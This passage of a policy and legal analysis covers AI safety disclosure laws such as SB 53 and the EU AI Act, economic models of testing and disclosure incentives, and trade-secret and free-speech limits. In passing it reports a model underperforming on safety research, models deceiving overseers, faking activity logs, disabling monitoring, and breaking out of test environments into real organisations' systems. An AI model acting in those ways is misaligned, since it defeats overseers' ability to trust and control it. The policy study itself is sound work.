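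Evaluation sets, which are collections of tasks for testing a model, are easier to share in one respect, because any model can attempt the same tasks. But while a toxicity study remains valid after a competitor reads it, an evaluation set may not, because a model whose training data includes the tasks may score well just by memorising the answers. Sharing tasks about weapons could also help an attacker.

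FIFRA offers a way around this because it lets a company benefit from a study without receiving a copy. An independent verifier could hold the evaluation set, run it on each developer's models and pass part of the fee to the company that wrote the tasks. Rivals would learn how their models performed without seeing the tasks.

### Who would set the price

The price of an evaluation set could be based on what it cost to build. Suppose a developer spends $14 million on one, and seven developers need to test for the same danger. Equal shares would be $2 million each, which would matter little to a large company but might matter to a small one. If they divided the cost in proportion to revenue instead, a developer with 1% of the group's combined revenue would pay $140,000. Newcomers under REACH have complained about prices that ignored the size of their business, so lawmakers should probably decide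 in advance how to divide the cost.

Safety methods would be much harder to price than pesticide tests. If researchers try fifty ideas before one works, someone has to decide whether rivals should pay for the other forty-nine. A price based only on the successful experiment would not cover the inventor's costs, while one based on the whole research programme would tempt the inventor to include unrelated costs. A royalty like Stauffer's would reward the most useful methods, but arbitrators would have to guess how much of a model's revenue came from the added safety. The EPA gave up on finding a formula even for pesticide tests, which are far more standardised than AI research.

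Arbitrators could still set the price if the law gave them some basic rules. FIFRA's rule that use can begin before the parties agree on a price would matter even more in AI, because a developer could otherwise prolong negotiations until the models were obsolete. Ten years of exclusive use would also be far too long, since AI models become outdated so quickly. A few months might be enough for ordinary methods, and lawmakers could allow no exclusive period for methods that help prevent a catastrophe, leaving payment as the reward. Developers negotiating as a group would also have to comply with antitrust law.

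Payment also depends on rivals needing what the inventor has, and chemical companies pay for one another's studies because they can't sell their products without the data. SB 53 does not require any particular test before a developer releases a model, and the FRONTIER Act would not clearly do so either. A developer offered access to a demanding evaluation set for $2 million could therefore decline and write an easier test of its own. Compensated sharing would work only if regulators first decided what evidence every developer must have.

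## How disclosure duties change what companies test and publish

Pesticide makers must produce the studies the EPA demands, but AI developers mostly choose their own tests, so a duty to disclose results may change which tests they run. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) used an economic model to show how such a duty can leave companies knowing less about the dangers of their own products. The model is a simplified mathematical account of how companies would behave if they cared only about profit. Most research on this question relies on such models, which can show that an effect is possible but do not measure its size.

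### When a company prefers not to look

Suppose a product is worth 100 to buyers if it is safe and 40 if it is risky, and the two are equally likely. The company can learn which it is by running a test that costs 10. Making the product costs nothing, and buyers pay what they think it is worth.

If the law makes the company disclose any test result, buyers know that a company without a result has not tested, and they pay it 70, the average of 100 and 40. If the company tests, it will receive 100 half the time and 40 the other half, which also averages 70, but the cost of the test reduces that average to 60, so it doesn't test.

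If disclosure is voluntary, a company that learns its product is safe will announce it, so buyers treat silence as bad news and pay a silent company 40. The company still tests, because testing earns it an average of 60 after the cost of the test. It would test even if buyers did not treat silence as bad news and paid silent companies 70. It could then sell for 100 after a good result and for 70 after hiding a bad one, an average of 75 after the cost of the test.

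| Rule | Average earnings if the company tests | Earnings if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory disclosure | 60 | 70 |
| Voluntary disclosure | 60 | 40 |
| Compulsory testing and disclosure | 60 | Not allowed |

In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a company's silence does not prove that it got a bad result, because testing costs more for some companies than for others. Suppose half the companies in the example would have to pay 35 for the test. They would not run it, and buyers could not tell them apart from companies hiding a bad result. Two-thirds of the silent companies would not have tested, and one-third would know their product was risky. Buyers would therefore pay 60 for a silent company's product, and a company with a bad result would gain 20 by not disclosing it.

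Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either compulsory or voluntary disclosure could be better for society. In their model, a duty to disclose reduces testing, but companies still do some because knowing the risk lets them set a more profitable price. Under voluntary disclosure, companies run more tests and so announce more good news. This benefit is a weak argument for voluntary disclosure in AI safety, where the main purpose of disclosure is to reveal bad news. If a company keeps a bad result secret, the extra test protects the public only if the company acts on it.

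### Requiring the test as well

In the example, requiring the test as well as its disclosure removes the problem, because the company can no longer earn 70 by staying ignorant. Polinsky and Shavell accept that compulsory disclosure would be desirable if the government could perfectly control what companies find out. In practice, regulators know too little to do that. American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one, and do not require tests of how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but need not test whether the smoke is toxic. A company that has passed the required test has little reason to try a harder one if it would have to disclose that result too.

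The EU code sets standards for how companies evaluate their models, while California's SB 53 does not specify any tests. Companies are therefore probably more tempted to test less under SB 53.

Enforcement can also discourage testing. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, use the American duty to post drug trial results as their main example. In their model, a test may be inconclusive, so a company that reports nothing may have nothing to report. An agency inspects the products of companies that report nothing. If it finds that a product is harmful, it also learns whether the company knew, and fines the company if it did.

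Suppose a company would earn $50 million by hiding a bad result, and nothing if it disclosed the result or was caught hiding it. If the agency catches one concealment in ten, it needs a fine of at least $450 million to remove the financial incentive to hide the result. If it catches half, a $50 million fine is enough. With a fine of $1 million, SB 53's maximum for one violation, it would have to catch about 98%.

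A company that faces a disclosure duty can avoid the fine for breaking it by not testing. Dahm and colleagues find that stricter enforcement makes companies report more honestly but test less. Inspections also make not testing more attractive, since buyers think better of an untested product once an agency has looked for faults and found none. The best fine may therefore be lower than the highest one possible, even though the standard economics of crime favours very high fines because they save money on inspectors. This can happen when the same policy covers several markets and a severe fine would end testing in one of them. Still, enforcement often left society better off in the examples that Dahm and colleagues explored.

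Their warning matters less for the trials a drug company needs for approval than for voluntary research, which includes much of AI safety testing.

A law can make a company reveal both that it is investigating something and what it finds. Wong, Yang and Zhukov (2024), in *Optimal Disclosure Mandate in Supply Chains*, consider companies that investigate the social and environmental harm done by their suppliers. When a company knows little about a supplier, outsiders learn most if the company can investigate privately and choose what to disclose, because otherwise it may not investigate. The case for open investigation and compulsory disclosure is stronger when the company already knows about the harm.

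AI developers can resemble either the uninformed company or the informed one. A researcher exploring a danger no one has yet seen is like the uninformed company. OpenAI was closer to the informed one when its staff had noticed GPT-6 Astra doing poor work on safety research but had not yet measured the problem. A law could exempt exploratory tests and require developers to investigate and report problems their staff already suspect.

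### Making the company pay for the harm

Under strict liability, a company must compensate people for any harm its product does, however careful it was. The risky product in the example is worth 60 less than the safe one because it does 60 in harm. If the company had to pay for that harm, buyers would offer 100 for either product. A bad test result would no longer lower the price, so the company would lose nothing by disclosing it. Polinsky and Shavell therefore find that compulsory and voluntary disclosure have the same effect under strict liability. Under negligence law, a company is liable only if it took too little care. Buyers bear the harm from a careful company's product, so the original problem returns.

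The result holds only if the company pays for all the harm. Friehe and Schulte, in *Uncertain product risk, information acquisition, and product liability*, find that a company may test too little when it is not fully liable. An AI developer is in that position if its model could do more damage than the company is worth. In a 2026 paper, Friehe and Schulte study how compulsory and voluntary disclosure affect testing, considering liability, what outsiders can observe, and whether the risks of different products are correlated. Correlation could matter a great deal in AI, because developers use similar training techniques and one company's bad result may make customers suspicious of the rest.

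Strict liability can also distort how much companies test, according to Lee's *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk*. A company may test too much in secret, so that it can repair or withdraw a harmful product before the public notices, or test too little for fear that a whistleblower will leak a bad result.

### Do developers need the results anyway?

One could reply to Polinsky and Shavell that AI companies will keep testing no matter what the law requires, because they need the results to improve their products. The example omits this motive, since its company can only respond to a risky product by lowering the price.

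Suppose the company could repair an unsafe product for 20, and buyers could verify the repair. Under compulsory disclosure, a company that tests would then earn 100 half the time and 80 the other half. That averages 90, or 80 after paying for the test, which is more than the 70 it could get without testing. The duty to disclose would no longer deter it from testing, as long as the repair cost less than 40.

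This reply is convincing for everyday faults. A developer that sells a coding assistant has to know how often the assistant deletes the wrong file, and can usually act on what it finds. The reply is less convincing for faults that nobody knows how to fix, which may include some of the most serious ones, such as a model's tendency to deceive its overseers. A company that expects a bad result and has no remedy gains little commercially from confirming it.

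It also fails when other people bear most of the harm. If buyers would pay 95 for the risky product because strangers suffer most of the damage, a repair costing 20 would raise the price by only 5. The company would not make the repair, so it would have no commercial reason to pay for the test. Self-interest will therefore probably do more to keep developers testing for reliability than for rare catastrophes, and a law that requires specific tests should concentrate on the catastrophes.

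### Warnings that tell rivals who is ahead

Publishing a finding can also change what competitors do. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, considers a laboratory that has proof of a dangerous capability in its model. If the laboratory publishes a warning, defenders can protect themselves, for instance by patching software. But advanced laboratories make dangerous findings more often than others, so a rival may also conclude that the laboratory is ahead. The rival may then speed up its own work, perhaps by bringing forward a training run. An advanced laboratory has more to lose if this happens, so it has more reason to stay silent.

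A warning gives a rival proof of the danger, which makes hurrying riskier, and evidence that the sender is ahead, which makes catching up more valuable. Speeding up is worth the danger only if the rival is sure enough that the sender is ahead. Under Ding's main condition, warnings cause some acceleration only if the share of advanced laboratories among all those with a dangerous finding is higher than this required level of certainty. In Ding's numerical case, the share is 70% and the required certainty is 60%.

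Even then, the two sides settle at a point where the rival speeds up after only 61% of warnings, and a warning implies exactly a 60% chance that the sender is ahead. If the rival always sped up, so many advanced laboratories would keep quiet that only 44% of warnings would come from them, and speeding up would be a mistake. If it never sped up, advanced laboratories would report as freely as the others, and the chance would return to 70%.

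The reporting rates depend on what each laboratory expects to lose by publishing. Publishing has a benefit of 4, and checking and redacting the finding costs between 0 and 12. If the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 3 and any other loses 1. The chance of this is 61%, so the expected losses are about 1.8 and 0.6. An advanced laboratory therefore publishes only if its costs are below about 2.2, while others publish if theirs are below about 3.4.

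Ding then adds a confidential channel that reaches fewer defenders and that the rival cannot see.

| | Public warnings only | With a confidential channel |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that report a dangerous finding | 18% | 31% |
| Other laboratories that report one | 28% | 33% |
| Public warnings after which the rival speeds up | 61% | 8% |
| Fall in the chance of an accident, in percentage points | 0.024 | 0.159 |

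The confidential channel works partly by discouraging the rival from speeding up after public warnings. If the rival sped up after more than 8% of them, every advanced laboratory would report confidentially instead. The remaining public warnings would all come from laboratories that were not ahead, so the rival would gain nothing by speeding up in response.

If publication were compulsory, advanced laboratories could not stay silent. A rival would therefore infer from each warning a 70% chance that the sender was ahead, and Ding finds that the rival would speed up every time. In the numerical example, a public warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, but the rival's speeding up raises it by 4. One project in five produces a dangerous finding, so a duty to publish every such finding would raise the average chance of an accident by 0.2 points. A duty to report every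 such finding through the confidential channel would lower it by 0.4 points, if laboratories kept running the same tests.

Rewarding publication can do harm for the same reason. When Ding raises the benefit of publishing from 4 to 7, more laboratories issue warnings, but the rival speeds up after every warning, and accidents become more likely than if nobody had published. An official who looked only at the warnings might think the policy had worked, because there would be more of them and they would be about as sound as before. To learn what laboratories leave out, Ding suggests pairing voluntary public warnings with compulsory, confidential evaluation logs held by an oversight body or outside evaluator.

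These results depend on numbers that Ding chose for illustration. They also depend on the rival being able to catch up, since news of an unbeatable lead could discourage it. And Ding's model assumes that a warning reveals nothing directly about capabilities, which is often untrue. When Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software, it also published results showing what Mythos could do. OpenAI soon expanded its programme for giving cyber defenders access to its models, though the programme had begun in February. Ding notes that public records cannot show whether the warning affected OpenAI's release schedule.

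There is clearer evidence that companies react to news of progress in general. OpenAI reported that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Rivals would learn little from a warning about a model already on sale, because they can test it themselves, but they could learn much more from a warning about an internal model. This is a good reason to keep reports on internal use confidential.

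### Capability findings and safety findings

Sharing research could slow competitors down if they shared the advances themselves. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, competing laboratories get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all followed a common rule on pace that maximised their joint returns, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 6%.

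Gan finds that if every laboratory published its capability findings at once, they would slow to the same pace without such a rule, because none could gain a commercial lead by hurrying. The rival Ding describes, by contrast, learns that it may be behind but not how to catch up. A law that makes companies publish evidence of danger could easily put competitors in that position.

Gan distinguishes between publishing capability findings and publishing safety findings, so this result is not an argument for laws like SB 53. The two kinds of finding overlap, however, since a test showing that a model can break into computer systems is both a warning to defenders and an advertisement of the model's ability. The result would also be hard to achieve, because companies publish after a delay, keep some research private and have foreign competitors who can read what they release. The figures of 18 months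 and 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are judgements rather than measurements.

Gan also calculated what would happen if safety research produced 25% more knowledge for the same effort. At an unchanged pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the laboratories would respond by moving faster, raising the share of computing power they devote to capability research from 50% to 61%, and the chance would end up at 66%. In the cases of more productive research that Gan tried, this faster race cancelled between 26% and 34% of the gain. Making companies share safety methods might have a similar effect, because each would learn more from the same amount of research. In that case, faster racing would cancel at most about a third of the benefit, so critics who object that better safety methods merely let companies race faster would be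 only partly right.

### What companies did after real disclosure rules

These predictions are hard to check because nobody can count the tests that companies decided not to run. Ding, citing Friehe and Schulte's 2026 paper, points out that a compulsory rule may also change both what companies test and what they publish. A fall in alarming reports could then mean safer products or fewer tests.

In 2019 the FDA ended an exemption that had kept reports of harm from some kinds of medical device out of public view, and released 6 million of these reports. Kao and Cunningham (2026), in *Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation*, found that innovation in the affected markets fell by 17%. Companies were reacting mainly to what they learned about competitors' products, and much less to losing the ability to hide problems with their own. This finding gives little support to Polinsky and Shavell's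 mechanism, which depends on the loss of secrecy. The fall in innovation is also in the opposite direction to the effect in Ding's model, though reports of injuries are not evidence that a competitor is ahead. The fall may not have been entirely bad for patients, if some of the abandoned devices would have had the same faults.

The evidence of defensive writing is stronger, since disclosure rules helped make American companies' annual reports longer and vaguer. Companies will also move out of a rule's reach. When companies had to file reports to stay on the OTC Bulletin Board, most of those not already filing left. An AI developer could similarly keep a model for internal use, which doesn't require a transparency report.

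Drug companies were already switching trial outcomes before the law required them to post results, so disclosure duties did not cause this relabelling. An AI developer required to report "safety evaluations" could avoid reporting them by calling them debugging. Lawmakers could make this harder by requiring companies to report results based on what they show, regardless of why the company ran the test.

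A disclosure duty can also lead companies to disclose less voluntarily. An EU law called Solvency II required insurers to publish standardised financial information. *Regulatory and Voluntary Reporting Interactions under Solvency II* (Kalista, Novotny-Farkas and Obernauer, 2026) compared insurers covered by the law with insurers outside it. It found that the covered insurers cut back their voluntary reports of "embedded value", an estimate of an insurer's value that includes future profits from existing policies. Investors may have lost little, because the compulsory figures included some of the same information.

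Disclosure duties can also change what companies outside the law publish. Breuer, Hombach and Müller (2021) found that unregulated companies disclosed less when regulated ones had to disclose, especially where the regulated companies' reports revealed more about the unregulated ones. Smaller AI developers, which SB 53 mostly exempts, might likewise publish less once customers could learn what to expect from the technology by reading the largest companies' reports.

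Replacing voluntary reports with compulsory ones would do more damage in AI than in insurance if the compulsory reports contained less. Anthropic's July 2026 account of its models' break-ins explained how they had happened. A company could leave out such an explanation if it came to treat SB 53's short incident statement as all it had to tell the public.

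## Trade secrets, free speech and other legal limits

A law that required more than SB 53's short incident statement would probably be challenged in court. American companies can argue that a disclosure duty takes their property without payment or forces them to speak, and courts have blocked state laws on each of these grounds. They can also try to withhold particular records by claiming legal privilege or citing constitutional limits on searches. European companies have fewer constitutional arguments, but can dispute what the AI Act covers and what officials may release.

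### When disclosure takes property

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property. The case concerned the law that lets pesticide makers rely on one another's studies. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data, and it objected to the EPA using the data to assess competitors' products and releasing it to the public.

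Courts decide whether a regulation amounts to a taking of property by considering the character of the government's action, its economic impact, and whether it upsets expectations the owner reasonably relied on when investing. In *Monsanto*, the company's expectations decided the question, and they depended on when it had submitted the data.

| Date of submission | What the law promised at the time | Could use or disclosure be a taking? |
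|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing about confidentiality | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Secrecy for data designated as trade secrets | Yes, unless Monsanto received adequate payment |
| After 30 September 1978 | Limited protection; the EPA could release most safety data | No |

In the last period, Monsanto knew the terms in advance and, in return for its data, received a valuable registration that let it sell its pesticide. If it valued secrecy more than the registration, it could sell only abroad. Justice O'Connor disagreed about the first period, arguing that publishing those data would also be a taking.

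A lower court had blocked the scheme, but the justices held that even where there was a taking, Monsanto could not stop the EPA and could only claim compensation from the government afterwards. They also rejected the argument that the law took property merely to benefit rivals, because Congress could legitimately want to avoid duplicate research and increase competition. The main question for a federal AI law under this clause would therefore be who pays for any taking.

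A footnote in *Monsanto* explains that a trade secret is valuable because it gives its owner an advantage over competitors. If publication reveals a product's harmful side effects and sales fall because customers think less of the product, that loss is not the taking of a trade secret. If the developer in the earlier pathogen example had to publish its bad result, it might lose customers, but its rivals would learn little they could use. Anthropic's rivals could learn much more from the training examples behind its classifier for blocking escapes, so a law that forced Anthropic to publish those would be much more likely to take property.

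### Why Massachusetts lost

Massachusetts lost a similar case in the First Circuit, *Philip Morris, Incorporated v. Reilly* (2002). A 1996 state law required tobacco companies to list the added ingredients in each brand, in order of quantity. The state could publish a list if there was a reasonable scientific basis for thinking that publication "could reduce risks to public health". The companies had spent millions developing their formulas, and some brands, such as Marlboro, were worth billions of dollars.

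Judge Juan Torruella's lead opinion distinguished *Monsanto* because the pesticide maker in that case had received a registration and a period of exclusive use. Massachusetts offered only permission to keep selling a lawful product, and Torruella did not think the state could demand a company's secrets in exchange for that. He also thought that the mere possibility of helping public health did not justify destroying such valuable secrets.

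Two other states, Texas and Minnesota, had avoided the problem. Texas collected full ingredient lists for each brand but kept trade secrets confidential. Minnesota made companies report only certain harmful additives, such as arsenic and lead, and published the reports. The tobacco companies complied with both laws without challenging them. An AI law could similarly require companies to give full test records to a regulator and make public only the results most directly related to danger.

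*Reilly* is a weaker precedent than its result suggests. The law firm Holland & Knight (2004) notes that the three judges split three ways, and that the court granted an injunction instead of money. In 2019 the Supreme Court said courts should generally not block a taking when the owner can sue for compensation. A state that lost such a case today might therefore have to pay for the secrets but still be able to publish them.

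California gives developers no licence in return for the reports SB 53 requires, but there is little for a court to call a taking because the law lets companies redact trade secrets from what they publish. A law without that exception would need another defence. The Supreme Court supplied one in a 2015 case about raisins, when it described *Monsanto* as a case about making companies disclose the hazards of dangerous products before they sell them. If courts accept that frontier models are hazardous, permission to sell them might be enough of a benefit in return for disclosure.

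Advance notice also helps the government. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), drug companies challenged an Oregon law that let the state publish trade secrets about prices if the public interest required it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, rejected their claim that any use of this power would be an unconstitutional taking. Even the judge who dissented on free speech agreed on this point, because Oregon's trade-secret law had long contained a public-interest exception. By December 2023, manufacturers had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets in their reports, and Oregon had published none of them.

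### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts are most lenient when the government requires a business to state facts about what it sells. The leading case, *Zauderer* (1985), concerned an Ohio lawyer whose advertisement said clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but did not mention that they might have to pay court costs. The Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require the missing information. Under *Zauderer*, a government can compel "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures if they are reasonably related to a legitimate aim, such as preventing deception, and are not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

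Restrictions on commercial speech normally face intermediate scrutiny, which requires the government to show that its rule directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. For noncommercial speech, courts usually apply strict scrutiny, which requires a rule narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few laws survive strict scrutiny, so much of the litigation over disclosure is about which test applies.

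In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court narrowed the lenient *Zauderer* test. California had ordered licensed pregnancy clinics, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The court held that the test did not apply because the notice described the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and because abortion was a controversial topic. It also rejected a separate notice for unlicensed clinics, finding that California had shown only a hypothetical harm and that the notice was too burdensome. But the majority said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings.

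The conflict minerals case, *NAM v. SEC*, shows how a duty to report facts can become a duty to express an opinion. Companies had to investigate whether minerals in their products had financed armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of Congo. If they could not rule this out, they had to say that the products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". In 2015 the federal appeals court in Washington struck down the required phrase because it thought the wording made companies confess to moral responsibility for a war, but it left in place the duties to investigate and file a report.

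Scientific disputes can raise the same problem. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit stopped California from requiring a cancer warning on products containing the weedkiller glyphosate. An international agency had classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic, but the EPA and other regulators disagreed. A compulsory label stating that a model "may cause human extinction" would face much the same objection, since experts disagree far more about extinction than about glyphosate. The objection would not apply to a compulsory statement of how often the model disabled its monitoring in a particular test.

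California lost again in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (Ninth Circuit, 2024). The state had required large social media companies to report to the Attorney General how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The court wrote that this made each company reveal "its policy opinion about contentious issues" (quoted in *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*, Eric Goldman's blog, 2024). It decided that the reports were not commercial speech and that requiring them probably violated the First Amendment.

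A month earlier, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court had blocked a requirement that businesses assess whether their online services might expose children to harmful material. AEI quotes the court's objection that the reports turned businesses into "censors for the State". The ruling poses a problem for AI laws because SB 53 also relies on risk assessments.

### Why facts given to a regulator are easier to defend

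In *Stolfi* the Ninth Circuit was more sympathetic to compulsory reports. Oregon's law covers drugs that cost at least $100 a month and have risen in price by 10% or more in a year. Manufacturers must tell a state agency their prices, revenues, profits and costs, and explain in a narrative why they raised the price. The agency publishes most of what it receives. The court held that the reports were commercial speech and that the duty passed intermediate scrutiny, so it did not need to decide whether the more lenient *Zauderer* test applied.

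Judge Carlos Bea dissented, mainly because he would have struck down the duty to explain price increases. Like the other two judges, he accepted the duties to report plain facts, including a drug's price, its revenue, how long it had been on the market and what it cost abroad.

According to Part of the Appeal's *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, an analysis of the ruling, the Ninth Circuit now applies strict scrutiny to reports to the government only if they require a political or ideological statement. This limit makes *Stolfi* consistent with *X Corp.* It also makes sense, because a company that fills in a government form is not delivering the state's message to its customers. Businesses have filed tax returns, accident reports and financial statements for generations, and a broad right to refuse would threaten all of these filings.

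Most of the questions Charnock and colleagues proposed for internal models fit this pattern. The share of training changes that an expert reviews is a fact, as is the gap OpenAI measured between GPT-6 Astra's safety and capabilities work. Whether that gap makes the model "misaligned" or materially increases catastrophic risk is a judgement. It would be legally safer for a regulator to collect the numbers and make that judgement itself.

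SB 53 requires both. A developer might argue that the duty to publish an assessment of catastrophic risk compels an opinion on a contentious subject, as in *X Corp.* California could answer that testing whether a model can help make a pathogen means examining a product's hazards, whereas deciding what counts as hate speech means judging other people's lawful speech. That would be a stronger answer than saying that SB 53 lets developers choose their own methods and thresholds, because the social media companies were also free to choose their own definitions.

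This answer is weaker for risks that arise from what a model says about politics or society, so SB 53's narrow definition of catastrophic risk probably makes the law easier to defend. A duty to report on a model's political persuasiveness would be closer to the law that California failed to defend in court.

### xAI's lawsuit and the laws it might affect

The first major test for AI disclosure involves a different California law, AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data. The summaries must cover at least twelve topics, including the datasets' sources, their size and whether they contain copyrighted material. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect, and published a limited summary the next day.

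In early March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law during the lawsuit. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found that xAI had not shown that its own were unusual in any particular way. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that he criticised the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". To win a property claim, a developer may therefore have to describe in some detail, at least to the judge, what it wants to keep secret.

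xAI came closer on free speech. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between products, and applied intermediate scrutiny. PPC Land reports that he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, partly because the evidence did not yet show whether California could achieve its aim with a narrower rule.

xAI appealed, arguing that California had offered no better justification than "consumer curiosity", according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes its brief on the other side, which argues that large technology companies control information the public needs as consumers and citizens. xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse the order on 18 November, and the court had not published a decision ten days later, as Popular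 AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, notes. AB 2013 remains in force in the meantime.

The appeal could help or hurt SB 53. Preventing mass deaths is a much stronger reason for disclosure than satisfying consumers' curiosity. But a report on catastrophic risk mostly benefits people who will never buy the model, so a court might find it harder to classify as commercial speech. If the court decided the public reports were not commercial speech, they could face strict scrutiny.

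No developer appears to have brought a comparable challenge to SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act as of early December 2026. The large companies already publish many of the documents that SB 53 requires, and suing to avoid publishing safety reports would look bad. The federal government may be more likely to challenge these laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and asked officials to identify any that unconstitutionally compel disclosure.

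The Supreme Court may also change the rules. In June 2026 it asked the federal government whether to hear the drug companies' appeal in *Stolfi*, according to Moreno's *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law* (2026). In their petition, summarised in SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day* (2026), the companies ask whether intermediate scrutiny is enough for compulsory reports about products, and whether companies in highly regulated industries can reasonably expect to keep any trade secrets. A ruling for the companies on the first question would endanger many state reporting laws, including those on AI.

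### Privilege, searches and self-incrimination

A company may be able to withhold some records even when the disclosure duty is valid. Attorney–client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, including an employee's conversation with the company's lawyer. But the Supreme Court held in *Upjohn* (1981) that the privilege does not protect the underlying facts. If engineers tell a lawyer that a model faked its activity logs, the company can withhold the lawyer's notes, but it cannot refuse to say what the model did.

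Material prepared for litigation has separate protection, which companies sometimes try to extend to an investigation by having lawyers commission it. In 2020, after a data breach at the bank Capital One, a federal court in Virginia ordered the company to hand over a consultant's report. The bank's lawyers had supervised the work, but the judge found that Capital One would have needed a similar report even without the prospect of a lawsuit. If an AI law required developers to investigate serious incidents, they would struggle to claim that they had investigated only to prepare for a lawsuit. Lawmakers could further reduce disputes by asking for logs and test results instead of internal memos.

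The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, but it gives companies only modest protection against demands for documents. Under *Morton Salt* (1950), an agency needs no evidence of wrongdoing if its request is within its legal authority, reasonably specific and relevant to its inquiry. A company must have a chance to object to the request in front of a neutral decision-maker, such as a judge, before it is punished for refusing. Inspectors normally need a warrant for a surprise visit unless the business is in one of a few closely regulated industries, such as firearms or mining, and AI development probably isn't one yet.

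Courts can also block standing disclosure duties that are too broad. In 2019 a federal judge blocked a New York City law that required Airbnb and a competitor to hand over monthly data on almost every host in the city. The judge thought the city was demanding far more than it needed. A law that made developers send a regulator all their test logs every month would invite the same objection. That is a reason to require regular summaries instead and let officials demand the logs behind them.

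American companies cannot invoke the Fifth Amendment's privilege against self-incrimination. Employees can refuse to give testimony that might lead to their own prosecution, but the Supreme Court held in *Braswell* (1988) that they cannot use that right to withhold company records in their possession. A developer must therefore hand over a memo showing that it knew of a danger, even if the memo could help convict it. EU law gives companies slightly more protection, since under the *Orkem* ruling (1989) they must produce documents in competition investigations but need not give answers that admit a violation.

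### Secrecy and research in Europe

EU law protects trade secrets mainly against people who obtain, use or reveal them unlawfully. The 2016 Trade Secrets Directive does not affect rules that require companies to disclose information to the public or to authorities in the public interest, so a developer cannot cite the directive to refuse a report that the AI Act requires.

Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to request only information that is strictly necessary and to protect any trade secrets in it, including source code. This duty of confidentiality makes it easier for the AI Office to demand sensitive evidence, but harder for it to share a useful safety method with other developers.

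Outsiders can still request documents under the EU's freedom of information rules, and two rulings on medicines help them. On 22 January 2020 the EU's Court of Justice rejected appeals by PTC Therapeutics, which wanted to keep a clinical trial report on a muscular dystrophy drug secret, and MSD, which objected to the release of toxicology studies on a veterinary medicine. The court allowed the European Medicines Agency to release both sets of documents with some redactions. It rejected the claim that such reports are confidential as a class. A company must identify the passages whose release would harm it and explain specifically how, and a hypothetical risk is not enough.

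These rulings would help a researcher who asked the AI Office for a developer's test results, but they might not be enough to get them. The rulings concerned products that the medicines agency had already approved, whereas the AI Office doesn't approve models. The court has accepted a general presumption of secrecy for other files, such as those in merger cases, and the office could argue that model reports deserve one too, particularly during an investigation. Releasing a report on how to defeat a model's safeguards could also harm public security, which is a separate ground for refusal.

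Developers have a more basic objection to reporting some internal tests, which is that the AI Act may not apply to them. Article 2(8) exempts "research, testing or development activity" on a model before its release, except for testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers disagree about whether the exemption covers the tests in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems, and the dispute affects the European Commission's inquiries into both companies.

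In the companies' favour, the tests were meant to stay inside closed environments, some of the models were unreleased, and an accidental escape is different from a planned real-world test of a product. But the attacks reached real organisations, which is the danger that the exception for real-world testing addresses. The exemption also applies only before release, so it should not cover new tests of a model already on sale.

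The exemption matters less for test results than for incidents. An exempt test can still appear in the model report if the company later releases the model, though perhaps months afterwards, but without a release the AI Office might never receive the result. Lawmakers could most safely remedy this by stating that the exemption ends when a test affects anyone outside the company.

### Duties from safest to most exposed

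The American cases suggest an order, starting with the duties that would be easiest to defend:

1. **Producing existing records in response to a specific, confidential demand.** After *Morton Salt*, a company can do little except claim privilege or argue that the request is too broad.
2. **Regularly reporting facts to a regulator in confidence.** *Stolfi* supports this even for reports that the state publishes, and the tobacco companies accepted it in Texas. The main danger is asking for too much, as New York City did.
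3. **Publishing test results for a model on sale.** The footnote in *Monsanto* answers most property claims over bad results, and a court would probably treat the numbers as commercial speech. Results for internal models are more exposed, because they do not help anyone choose a product.
4. **Publishing the company's own assessment of catastrophic risk.** SB 53 requires this, and *X Corp.* is the obvious precedent against it. California has a good answer, but no court has yet accepted it.
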